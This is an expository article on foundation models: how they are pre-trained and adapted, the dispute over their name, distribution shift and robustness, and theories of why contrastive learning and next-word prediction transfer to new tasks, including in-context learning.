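# Foundation models: why they transfer across tasks, how robust they are, and what their wide use puts at risk

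## What a foundation model is and what robustness means

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on a large and varied body of data, and that the developer or others then use for many different tasks. The best-known are the language models behind chatbots; others work on images, speech, protein sequences or molecules. The term dates from August 2021, when a large group of researchers at Stanford University published a survey of such systems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks, which are the model's later uses, such as sorting X-rays or summarising contracts.

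A team that wanted a spam filter used to collect labelled spam and train a model only for that purpose. A foundation model does most of its learning in pre-training, before anyone has chosen a task. It is not obvious why this helps, or how well the model works on data unlike its training data.

### Training without labels

A person has to write each label, and the cost of that work limits how much labelled data anyone can collect. Self-supervised learning instead takes the labels from the data itself. Four training tasks matter most here.

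The simplest training task is predicting the next word. The model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and training raises the probability of the word that did. After "The capital of France is", the text itself supplies the answer, "Paris". (The unit is actually a token, which is a word or a piece of one.) OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way. BERT, a Google model, learned by filling in masked parts of a text. Given "I like ___ sprouts", it had to recover the missing word from the words on both sides. Models can learn from images in the same way, by filling in hidden patches of a picture.

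A model can be trained to match two altered views of the same input, with no part hidden. For example, the views might be two different crops of one photograph of a dog, one with its colours changed. Training pushes the model to compute similar vectors for the two crops and, in the most common version, dissimilar vectors for crops of other photographs. Such a vector is a representation, and its entries are features. The choice of alterations affects these features. Training on shifted colours teaches a model to disregard colour, which does no harm when recognising dogs but makes the model a poor starting point for telling ripe tomatoes from green ones.

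OpenAI's CLIP is trained to match images to captions. One network turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and training brings the vectors of true pairs closer together. People had written the captions mostly for readers of web pages, so nobody had to pay for annotation.

All four tasks have the same mathematical form. Write θ for the model's weights, p_pre for the source of the training data and ℓ(x; θ) for the penalty on a single item x. Pre-training then looks for the θ that minimises

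L_pre(θ) = E[ℓ(x; θ)], with x drawn from p_pre.

That expression does not include any downstream task. Bommasani and colleagues say the core problem for a theory of foundation models is to explain why a low L_pre should produce good results on other tasks, with other data.

### Adapting the model to a task

In prompting, the user describes the task in the input, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model's weights stay the same. For example, adding "TL;DR" after an article prompts a language model to summarize it. Using a model without any labelled examples is called zero-shot. To classify images zero-shot with CLIP, the user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the caption whose vector is nearest to the image's.

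A linear probe also leaves the model unchanged, but trains a small classifier on its features. The classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the features. With 768 features and ten classes, that adds 7,680 weights, far fewer than the model itself has. A classifier this simple can only succeed if the features already separate the classes, which is why researchers also use linear probes to evaluate a model's features.

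Full fine-tuning adds a new output layer and continues training on labelled examples, updating every weight. It is flexible but takes a lot of storage, since each task needs its own copy of the whole model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids these copies by freezing a weight matrix W and learning a correction made of two thin matrices, so the adapted layer uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, training updates only 16,000. According to Bommasani and colleagues, lightweight methods like this sometimes match full fine-tuning while updating a thousandth as many parameters.

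Whether customers can fine-tune a model or only prompt it often depends on their access to it. A company that sells only a model's outputs leaves its customers with prompting, because fine-tuning requires the weights or a service that updates them on the customer's behalf. More recent accounts, such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), also include reinforcement learning among the ways to adapt a model. It also changes the weights, but uses a score for each output instead of the correct answers used in ordinary fine-tuning.

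### From word embeddings to a disputed name

Pre-training predates the term "foundation model". Computer-vision researchers had long trained models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned them for other tasks. In language processing, pre-training began with word embeddings, which gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. By 2018, models such as ELMo and the first GPT computed vectors that depended on the surrounding sentence. BERT followed late that year and used the Transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage in parallel and so runs efficiently on modern chips.

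Bommasani and colleagues describe the change that came with BERT as partly sociological. Self-supervised language modelling was one speciality within language processing before 2019, but afterwards almost everyone in the field built on it. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. It could take on a new task from a prompt alone, an ability its developers had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated.

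The Stanford group wanted a name for the whole class of models and found the existing terms inadequate, as Bommasani and Liang (2021) explain in *Reflections on Foundation Models*. "Large language model" left out images and proteins, "self-supervised model" named only the training objective, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything interesting happened after pre-training. The group debated for weeks and held a tournament of candidates, including "pluripotent model". The group chose "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished by itself and because whatever stands on it depends on its soundness. The report acknowledged that "we do not fully understand the nature or quality of the foundation" and did not claim that the existing models were sound.

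Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, quoted that admission and asked "why grandiosely call them foundation models at all?" They compared the models with an operating system, on which a programmer can build a word processor because storing and retrieving files works essentially every time. GPT-3 had no such reliability. When they gave it a story about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

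The best-known attack came from Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, at Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Foundation Models* on 23 and 24 August 2021. He called the models "castles in the air" with "no foundations whatsoever". *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021) argues that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that language models lack this grounding. This objection is different from the complaint about poor understanding. Malik accepted pre-training as a method, which his own group had used for object detection in 2014, but doubted that it could serve as the template for all of AI research.

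In Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute also objected that someone who searches for the new term will not find the earlier criticism of large language models.

Bommasani and Liang conceded that risk. On the main point, they replied that they had deliberately chosen "foundation" over "foundational" because a foundation can be shaky, and that they never meant the foundation of AI as a science. They told Malik that models can be grounded, citing CLIP and a model trained on YouTube videos with transcribed speech. This answers about half of his argument, because a model that learns from video still does not act on anything. They defended the word against Marcus and Davis but granted the substance of their criticism, since the name describes a role and leaves open whether a given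 model is fit for it. Marcus and Davis's demand for reliability still applies, though some of their evidence is dated. They wrote that foundation models had no natural way to interface with databases, but Yang and colleagues now survey systems that retrieve documents from outside stores before answering.

### Distribution shift

One measurable part of reliability is whether a model stays accurate when the data change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it is used on. Yang and colleagues sort shifts into three kinds. In what follows, x is the input, y is the correct label and p is how often things occur.

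In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a classifier tuned on photographs is used on pencil sketches, because a drawing of a dog is still labeled "dog".

Label shift is a change in how common the labels are, p(y), while each class looks the same, so p(x|y) doesn't change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, where the symptoms of the disease stay the same but a patient who shows them is now more likely to have it. Suppose a symptom is 20 times as common among the ill as among the healthy. If 1% of patients are ill, someone with the symptom has about a 17% chance of being ill; if 10% are, the chance is about 69%. A classifier tuned before the outbreak will keep producing the lower figure. If the new frequencies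 are known, this is easy to correct with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. The correction multiplies each class's predicted probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Concept shift has no such formula, because the relation between input and label changes in a way nobody knows beforehand. For example, radiologists who labelled certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might label the same patches as COVID-19 afterwards. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or a new loan policy as the typical cause in credit scoring. Concept shift affects language models whenever facts change. A model trained on data from before 2023 may well give Paris Saint-Germain rather than Inter Miami as Lionel Messi's current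 team.

These categories can overlap. In the pandemic example, p(y|x) also changed, from 17% to 69%, so a loose definition of concept shift would include label shift. Stricter definitions require p(x) or p(y) to stay fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that covariate shift and label shift can also coincide. For example, healthy people might always score between 0 and 1 on a blood test, and ill people between 2 and 3. If illness becomes more common, the label frequencies change but the distribution of scores within each group does not, which is label shift. The overall distribution of scores also changes, while a score of 2.5 still means illness, so this is covariate shift too.

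Pre-training makes it harder to say what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). Bommasani and colleagues describe a model that learns from unlabelled satellite images of the whole world, is fine-tuned to predict poverty from labelled examples in Nigeria, and then has to work in Malawi. Malawi is OOD relative to the Nigerian labels, but the pre-training data may have included images of Malawi. Calling data OOD for a foundation model therefore means little unless one specifies the reference distribution. Choosing that reference is even harder in zero-shot use, where there is no labelled task data. The Malawi case probably also mixes the kinds of shift, because the landscape differs, the share of poor households may differ, and a tin roof may not indicate the same income in both countries.

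### What OOD accuracy leaves out

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on data from a source other than the reference. A model can have high OOD accuracy just because it is more accurate overall, so effective robustness measures how far OOD accuracy exceeds what in-distribution accuracy would predict. Three other properties are also called robustness or are closely related to it, and high OOD accuracy guarantees none of them.

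Resistance to adversarial inputs is a model's ability to keep working when an attacker searches for a change to the input that will make it fail. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers measure this resistance by the worst case within a permitted set of changes, whereas OOD accuracy is an average over data that was not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. Progress on one has not always brought progress on the other. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2021 that CLIP was surprisingly robust to natural shifts, but that foundation models in general had gained little against worst-case perturbations.

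A model is stable under small edits if its output stays the same when the wording of the input changes but the meaning does not. This stability can fail even without an attacker. GPT-3, for example, became dramatically better at addition when users put commas into the numbers. A model can also be perfectly stable without being accurate, for instance by answering "yes" to everything.

Detecting that an input is unfamiliar is a different task, with a yes-or-no answer. A detector computes a score for each input and flags those that fall below a threshold. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treated the 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar and tested with images of other things, such as textures and scenes. A classifier limited to those 1,000 classes has no right answer for such images, so OOD accuracy is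 undefined on them. The researchers used DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained on images without captions, and scored each image by its distance to the nearest familiar ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted an average of 29% of the unfamiliar ones across four test sets. That was comparable to a more elaborate method that involved fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 itself on ImageNet, detection got worse on three of the four sets.

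## Why matching two views of the same thing produces reusable features

A model can be trained without labels to match two crops of the same photograph, yet a linear probe on its features can often tell dogs from cats. Two crops of a dog photograph both show the dog, but they may also share the lighting, the lawn and the camera's colour cast, and nothing in the training task identifies the dog as what matters. Early theories dealt with this by assuming that the two views have only their class in common. Later theories dropped that assumption, and a recent one quantifies how much of any particular task the features retain.

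### Hidden classes

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) assumed that unlabelled data come from hidden classes such as "dog" and "tree". In their model, a matching pair is two items drawn independently from one class. A third item, the negative sample, comes from a class picked independently of the first. The training loss is high when the first item's features are more similar to the negative sample's than to its partner's.

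To see why this helps with classification, take the average feature vector of all dogs and that of all trees, and label a new image by the average it matches better. Contrastive training effectively runs this classifier with one random dog and one random tree in place of the averages. A random example is a noisier guide than an average, and for the loss functions in question the noise can only raise the loss. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low classification loss:

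L_class ≤ (L_pair − τ) / (1 − τ)

Here L_pair is the contrastive loss, L_class is the average loss when telling two random classes apart, and τ is the probability that the negative sample comes from the same class as the pair. With finite data, the bound has another term, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows. With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.28 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.2.

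The cases counted by τ are a problem because training pushes the features of two dogs apart, and the loss in those cases averages at least 1 whatever the features are. Arora and colleagues also constructed an example in which training yields features far worse than the best available. Their theorem assumes that later tasks use the same hidden classes as the pre-training data, so it does not cover transfer to classes absent from that data.

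### A graph of altered images

Two crops of one bulldog photograph are much more alike than two independent photographs of dogs. The crops are independent only once the photograph itself is given, so the hidden-class theory, which assumes independence given the class, poorly fits how people train image models. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) made this objection in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* and replaced the independence assumption with a graph.

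Every possible altered image is a node in this graph. The weight of the edge between two nodes is the probability that a randomly picked photograph yields both. A crop of a husky and a crop of a Birman cat almost never come from the same photograph, so almost no edges run between dogs and cats. Two very different pictures of French bulldogs may have no direct edge, but a chain of intermediate bulldog pictures connects them. Most of those intermediate pictures are not in any data set, so the theory depends on the network generalising from the images it was trained on.

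Contrastive training on this graph resembles spectral clustering, a classical method that uses the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of edge weights to find groups with few edges between them. HaoChen and colleagues proved that one obtains these eigenvectors by minimising

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x and x⁺ are two views of one image and x⁻ is a view of an independently drawn image. The first term pulls matching views together and the second pushes unrelated views towards right angles. The result is exact only up to a linear transformation, but a linear probe can undo that.

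Their main theorem limits the error of the best linear probe to the order of α/ρ². Here α is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees a single altered image, so it is small when alterations rarely make a dog look like a cat. ρ measures how firmly the clusters hold together. Dividing the graph into more pieces than it has clusters cuts at least a share ρ of the edges of some piece. The theorem also requires the model to have more than twice as many features as there are clusters.

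This partly explains reuse. Each dog breed can form its own cluster, and a later user can group the breeds into "dog", or into large and small dogs, without retraining the model. The number of labelled examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. However, the theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it doesn't give a numerical error rate for a given task.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, avoided assumptions about the data. They compared the ordinary contrastive loss with a version that uses labels to leave out negative samples from the same class. For C classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)), which is about 0.6 for ten classes and 0.007 for a thousand. But this bound holds for every labelling with classes of that size, including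 random ones. Random labels do not carry over to new images, so the small difference between the losses cannot by itself explain which tasks the features transfer to.

### Patterns that stay stable across views

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, addressed that question directly. Their starting point is a function f that assigns a number to each view, for example +1 if a face is smiling and −1 if it is not. The two-view operator T replaces f(x) with the average value of f on a second view of the same instance:

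(Tf)(x) = E[f(X₂) | X₁ = x].

Suppose the second view shows the same expression as the first in 98% of cases. The average of f over second views is then 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 for a smiling face and −0.96 for an unsmiling one, so T has multiplied f by 0.96. A function that T only multiplies by a number λ is an eigenfunction of T, and λ is its eigenvalue. If strong colour changes keep light hair light and dark hair dark in only 60% of second views, the eigenvalue for hair colour is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A pattern that the alterations scramble completely has an eigenvalue of 0.

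Applying T amounts to taking one random step along the edges of HaoChen's graph. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) used such steps to show that the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues nearest 1 change least between views. *Contextures* (2025) covers pairs whose members may be different kinds of data, such as an image and its caption, and finds that the best d features span the d leading patterns of the corresponding operator.

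Training in the 2026 theory maximises the average agreement E[F(X₁)·F(X₂)], where F(x) is the vector of the model's r features. Constant features would agree perfectly but carry no information, so the features must also be centred and whitened, meaning that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated.

Each feature is a mixture of eigenfunctions, so the total agreement under that constraint is a weighted sum of eigenvalues, in which no weight can exceed 1 and the weights add up to r. The sum is largest when the r largest eigenvalues each have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. With eigenvalues of 0.96, 0.8 and 0.2 and room for two features, the best total is 1.76, and swapping the second pattern for the third would lower it to 1.16. An ideal model therefore keeps exactly the r most stable patterns, provided there is no tie for the last place, though its individual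 features may be blends of these patterns.

### How much of a task survives

No label has come into the argument so far. To bring in a task, let the label Y be +1 or −1, with both equally common, and let η(x) be the average label given a single view. If a view makes a smile 90% likely, η is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The function η therefore holds everything that one view reveals about the label. Its overlap with the j-th eigenfunction is a number βⱼ, and the captured posterior energy is

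B = β₁² + β₂² + … + β_r².

B lies between 0 and 1. If a task has overlaps of 0.9 and 0.3 with two of the retained patterns and none with the others, then B = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. A low B can mean that the model has discarded the relevant patterns, or that a single view never contained much information about the label. Dividing B by the total energy of η distinguishes the two cases.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns from face images with altered colours. They suggest that it might keep whether a person is smiling and lose their hair colour, but they don't report this as a measured result. Whether the model loses hair colour depends on the number of features, r, as well as on hair colour's eigenvalue, because a model with enough features can keep even fairly unstable patterns. With few features, it keeps the more stable patterns instead, and these may not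 be useful, such as a background that appears in both crops.

People choose the alterations that create the two views, and this choice brings in knowledge about later tasks even without labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a small example in which the task is to tell which of two intersecting discs a point belongs to. A conventional classifier trained on 15 labelled points reached about 70% accuracy. Another classifier used the same 15 labels, but with features learned from up to 1,000 unlabelled points by VICReg, a view-matching method that discourages constant or correlated features. Its accuracy rose as the unlabelled data grew. Kernel PCA, an older technique that uses no alterations, gained nothing from the extra data. But one of the two alterations tried with VICReg rotated each point within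 its own disc, which requires knowing the point's label. Cropping a photograph is a much weaker hint of the same sort, because it builds in the assumption that what matters in the picture survives the crop.

### Why a few labels can be enough

B also determines the geometry of the classes. In whitened features, the averages of the two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of √B, so the squared distance between them is 4B. The total variance along the line through them is 1. The gap between the classes accounts for B of this, which leaves an average of 1 − B within each class. Adding the two classes' variances and dividing by the squared distance gives the directional variance:

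2(1 − B)/(4B) = (1 − B)/(2B).

This is about 0.06 for B = 0.9 and 0.5 for B = 0.5. The corresponding figure for spread in all directions is (r − B)/(2B), which is about 5 with ten features and B = 0.9. Smiling faces can therefore differ widely in the feature space yet be easy to separate from unsmiling ones, because most of the spread runs in directions that do not affect the decision. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) found this in practice with a range of training methods. Directional variance fell sharply during pre-training, while the overall spread within classes stayed large.

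The simplest way to use such features is to average those of m labelled images per class and assign each new image to the nearer average. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues prove that the expected error of this classifier is at most

1 − B + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB).

The first term, 1 − B, is the part of the task the features do not capture. The second comes from estimating each class average with only m images, and it grows with r because every additional feature adds noise. The third bounds the chance that the estimated averages point in the wrong direction altogether.

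With r = 10, m = 100 and B = 0.9, the three terms are 0.1, 0.091 and 0.0006, for a bound of about 0.19. At B = 0.5 they are 0.5, 0.095 and 0.005, for a bound of 0.60. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, so the second bound guarantees nothing better than guessing, and more labels would not change that because the bound never falls below 1 − B. The classifier may still do well. If the features within each class were normally distributed with equal spread, B = 0.5 and plentiful labels would give an error of only about 16%. The theorem's bound is looser because it has to hold for every distribution.

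A related result is that when a model captures two unrelated tasks well, the lines along which their classes separate are nearly at right angles, so changing one attribute barely moves an image along the other's line. With three such yes-or-no attributes, for instance smiling, wearing glasses and wearing a hat, the averages of the eight combinations lie near the corners of a box. This arrangement illustrates how one set of features can serve many users.

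### Tests on face images

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained two models on it from scratch, one with VICReg and one with W-MSE, which whitens the features explicitly. They also used three public models pre-trained on ImageNet.

The features captured some attributes much better than others. B came close to 1 for the best-captured attributes at a moderate number of features, but the average over all 40 remained lower. Trained models captured more than randomly initialised networks across a broad range of feature counts.

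The researchers estimated B on one half of the training images and measured directional variance on the other half. Prediction and measurement agreed closely over more than two orders of magnitude. However, the formula (1 − B)/(2B) follows algebraically from whitening and would also hold for an untrained network. The agreement therefore shows only that the estimates carry over to new images from the same collection. It doesn't test the claim that training selects the most stable patterns.

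Another experiment comes closer to testing that claim. Without using labels, the researchers found the most stable directions within each model's features and calculated how much of each attribute lay in them. They compared this with B for the full set of features. For the two models trained on CelebA, the stable directions made up nearly the whole space, so a match was expected. For the ImageNet models there were fewer of them (763 directions out of 2,048 features for VICReg), but the median difference in B was still below 0.05. The attributes the features captured therefore lay mostly in directions that were stable across views. I-JEPA, one of the three ImageNet models, learned by predicting hidden parts of images, so the altered pairs in the test were only a stand-in for its real training task.

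Few-shot error fell as B rose, and it stayed below the theoretical bound in every configuration tested. For telling men from women, the bound for the W-MSE model was 0.49 with one labelled image per class, 0.25 with five and 0.16 with 500. The best of three earlier bounds was 2.05 with 500 images, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Part of the improvement comes from choosing the best number of features for each m, whereas the earlier bounds used all of them. With one image per class, the formula can fall below 0.5 only if r = 1, so a single direction must have had a B of about 0.81 for this attribute.

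However, estimating B took tens of thousands of labelled images. Someone with five labels could not compute the bound for a new task, so for now the bound is more useful for explaining good few-shot results than for predicting them.

The prediction about several tasks also held in 1,646 combinations of three attributes. The better a model captured the three attributes, the closer their averages came to the corners of the predicted box, and the closer the separating lines came to being at right angles to each other.

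### Real networks and new data

The exact results apply to a model that has reached the best possible value of its objective on unlimited data, with perfectly whitened features and two equally common classes. Methods such as VICReg relax the whitening by penalising correlated features without forbidding them. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues show that an idealised version of this still selects the same r patterns but stretches the more stable ones. Whitening the features afterwards removes the distortion. The researchers leave finite data and imperfect training as open problems.

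A larger gap is that the proof allows the model to be any possible function, whereas a real network learns some functions much more easily than others. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) uses simple experiments and constructed examples to argue that theories based only on the loss are incomplete for this reason. HaoChen and Ma (2022) then proved, in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, that a model of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and misses many others. This helps explain why real models work with far fewer features than the data have clusters, which the 2021 theorem does not allow.

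In the experiments of *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), when the training pairs violated a condition on their diversity, training with the contrastive loss failed to recover the underlying geometry of the data, no matter how much data was used. Recovery then required constraints built into the model. Two networks with equally low losses could therefore support different tasks, yet the operator T would be the same for both, because it depends only on the data and the alterations.

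The theory also does not cover a change of distribution between pre-training and use. It assumes that the labelled images and the test images both come from the distribution that defines T. On other data, the features may no longer be whitened, the class averages may move, and stable patterns may become unstable. The experiments that applied ImageNet models to faces do not test this, because the researchers estimated the stable directions, the whitening and B afresh on CelebA. The results show how features behave once they have been measured on the new data, but do not explain why pre-training on ImageNet produced features that suit faces.

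## Why predicting the next word prepares a model for other tasks

The guarantees for view matching don't apply to next-word prediction, because it involves no pairs of views. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) built a theory of transfer on the observation that a user can often turn a task such as judging whether a film review is favourable into one of continuing text, which a language model has learned to do.

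### Classification as sentence completion

Suppose a review ends with "I would happily watch it again." A happy emoticon is more likely to come next than a sad one, but both are unlikely because most of the probability goes to words that commonly start a sentence, such as "The". Adding "This film was" to the end makes a word such as "good" or "bad" much more likely to come next. If the model then gives "good" a probability of 6% and "bad" 2%, the difference is 0.04, and the positive sign indicates a favourable review. After an unfavourable review, the probabilities might be 1% and 5%, for a difference of −0.04.

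This rule is a linear classifier. Its inputs are the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary, and it gives "good" a weight of 1, "bad" a weight of −1 and every other word a weight of 0. Giving nonzero weights to words like "boring" and "charming" would make it more accurate. For sorting news articles by topic, the words added after each article could be "This article is about".

Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a linear classifier with moderate weights can solve it from the true next-word probabilities, meaning how often each word follows a given text. In the exact definition, B is the largest weight allowed, and τ is the loss of the best classifier within that limit. Weight size matters because the hinge loss, a standard loss for such classifiers, reaches zero only when the score is at least 1 on the correct side. The scores in the film example are ±0.04, so the weights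 would have to be 25 and −25 for the loss to reach zero. B has to be larger when the words that indicate the answer are rarer.

A real model only approximates the true probabilities. Let ε be the amount by which its average prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible value. A linear classifier on the model's probabilities can then achieve

L_task ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ),

where γ measures how much of the pre-training text resembles the task's text. If 1% of it consists of reviews like those in the task, γ is 0.01.

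The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that a model with an excess loss of ε predicts probabilities within a distance of order √ε of the true ones. Weights of at most B can multiply that distance by at most B. Dividing by γ covers the worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on film reviews. If γ = 0.01, its excess loss on reviews could be 100 times its average.

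Halving the second term therefore requires cutting ε to a quarter of its value. With B = 25, ε = 0.0001 and γ = 1, the term is about 0.35. With γ = 0.01 it is 3.5, and the bound is then useless, since a classifier that always outputs 0 has a hinge loss of 1. The theorem gives a reason to expect better prediction to help with classification, but it is too loose to forecast error rates. Saunshi and colleagues point out that the penalty for a small γ nearly disappears if the model's errors are spread evenly over all kinds of text.

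### Which tasks fit

The theorem implies that if the true next-word probabilities can be used to solve a task, a good language model's predictions can be too. The argument depends mostly on its premise that the true probabilities are useful for the task in question.

Saunshi and colleagues tested the premise on sentences from film reviews, using the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters). A linear classifier that used the probabilities of at most 30 chosen tokens was 82.6% accurate, and one that used only the happy and sad emoticons was 78.7% accurate. Adding "This movie is" to each sentence raised the 30-token classifier's accuracy to 85.4%. The choice of words mattered, since randomly compressing all the probabilities into 768 numbers gave only 67.5%. A linear classifier on the model's own 768 features reached 87.5%, and fine-tuning the model reached 91.4%.

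The premise therefore holds well for sentiment, as expected, because people often describe a film and then give a verdict on it. Pre-training helped mainly where labelled examples were few. Simply counting short word sequences scored 80.9% on the film sentences, but on a much larger set of news articles it scored 92.4%, compared with 90.7% for the GPT-2 features.

Some tasks with definite answers do not fit the premise. For example, the next word in a review hardly depends on whether the review contains an even number of words. Tasks that require distinguishing near-synonyms are also doubtful. A model computes its word probabilities from a feature vector far shorter than the vocabulary, so even with ideal training it gets only certain combinations of those probabilities exactly right. Saunshi and colleagues argue informally that these combinations will separate words with very different meanings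 but may miss finer distinctions. The theorem does not cover translation or summarisation, because their output is a text rather than a class.

The theory is also incomplete where it does apply. Its stronger version covers an average of the word vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. These averages scored 83.3% on the film sentences, while the ordinary features scored 87.5%. The ordinary features did better on every task tested, and Saunshi and colleagues could not explain why.

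### Examples in the prompt as evidence

In the film example, the user has to know which words to compare. GPT-3 often didn't need the user to choose them if the prompt contained worked examples. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", it gave "Polish" the highest probability of coming next. Researchers call this in-context learning.

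Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. They assumed that each document in the training data follows a hidden concept, which determines what tends to come after what. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. Predicting the next word well requires working out the concept from the text so far, and a prompt with examples can set off the same inference:

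p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts. As the examples accumulate, p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept they share.

Two concepts might be equally likely at first, one in which a nationality follows the name and one in which a profession does. If each example is four times as probable under the nationality concept, one example gives odds of 4 to 1 in its favor, two give 16 to 1, and three give 64 to 1, which is a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. The model's answer then depends almost entirely on the nationality concept.

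Multiplying the odds like this treats the examples as separate pieces of evidence, but the model reads one continuous text. A biography does not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the jump itself may make the wrong concept look more likely. If a jump favours the wrong concept by at most 2 to 1, each example still favours the right one by at least 2 to 1 overall, and three examples favour it by at least 8 to 1, or 89%. There is no such guarantee if a jump can favour the wrong concept by 5 to 1. More generally, Xie and colleagues prove in their main theorem that the predictions become the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided the evidence within an example outweighs the worst effect of the jumps for every rival concept. Longer examples help because the inputs are evidence too; a list of famous names, for instance, already suggests biography.

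The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt occurs in it. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept. It also failed when the prompts followed concepts absent from training, as would be expected if the examples only select among concepts learned in training.

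Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the simple calculation multiplies 4 by 4 by 4 and gives 64 in any order. Another objection involves a consistency rule for Bayesian predictions called the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after one more example drawn from that current prediction. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), researchers found that year that large language models violate this rule and concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian. So the account of Xie and colleagues describes real models approximately at best.

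### Wrong and swapped labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, which is surprisingly little if the labels are evidence about the task. The study tested six language models on 26 data sets, with two methods of reading off the answer. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text did more harm, lowering performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label.

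This partly fits the Bayesian account, since the inputs and the set of possible labels help identify the task even when the pairings are wrong. Random labels are also a mild test because, in a two-class task, about half of them are correct by chance, so the evidence for the labels' usual meaning and for the reverse roughly cancels out. Making every label wrong lowered one model's classification score by nearly 10 points, though the model, GPT-J, still did better than with no examples.

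*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a harsher test, in which the labels were swapped consistently, so that every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative". Answers were scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the prompt should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where a complete reversal would have taken it to 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. These results are compatible with those of Min and colleagues, who had tested GPT-3 and smaller models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that swapping labels usually reduced accuracy significantly.

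Lu and colleagues then replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", so the model could learn what the labels meant only from the pairings. Large models lost little accuracy compared with small ones. On two of the harder tasks, the largest version of OpenAI's Codex exceeded 80% while the smaller versions stayed near chance. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following swapped labels. When the labels were swapped, the tuned models' accuracy, measured against the original labels, no longer fell below chance, whereas an untuned PaLM's had dropped to 31%.

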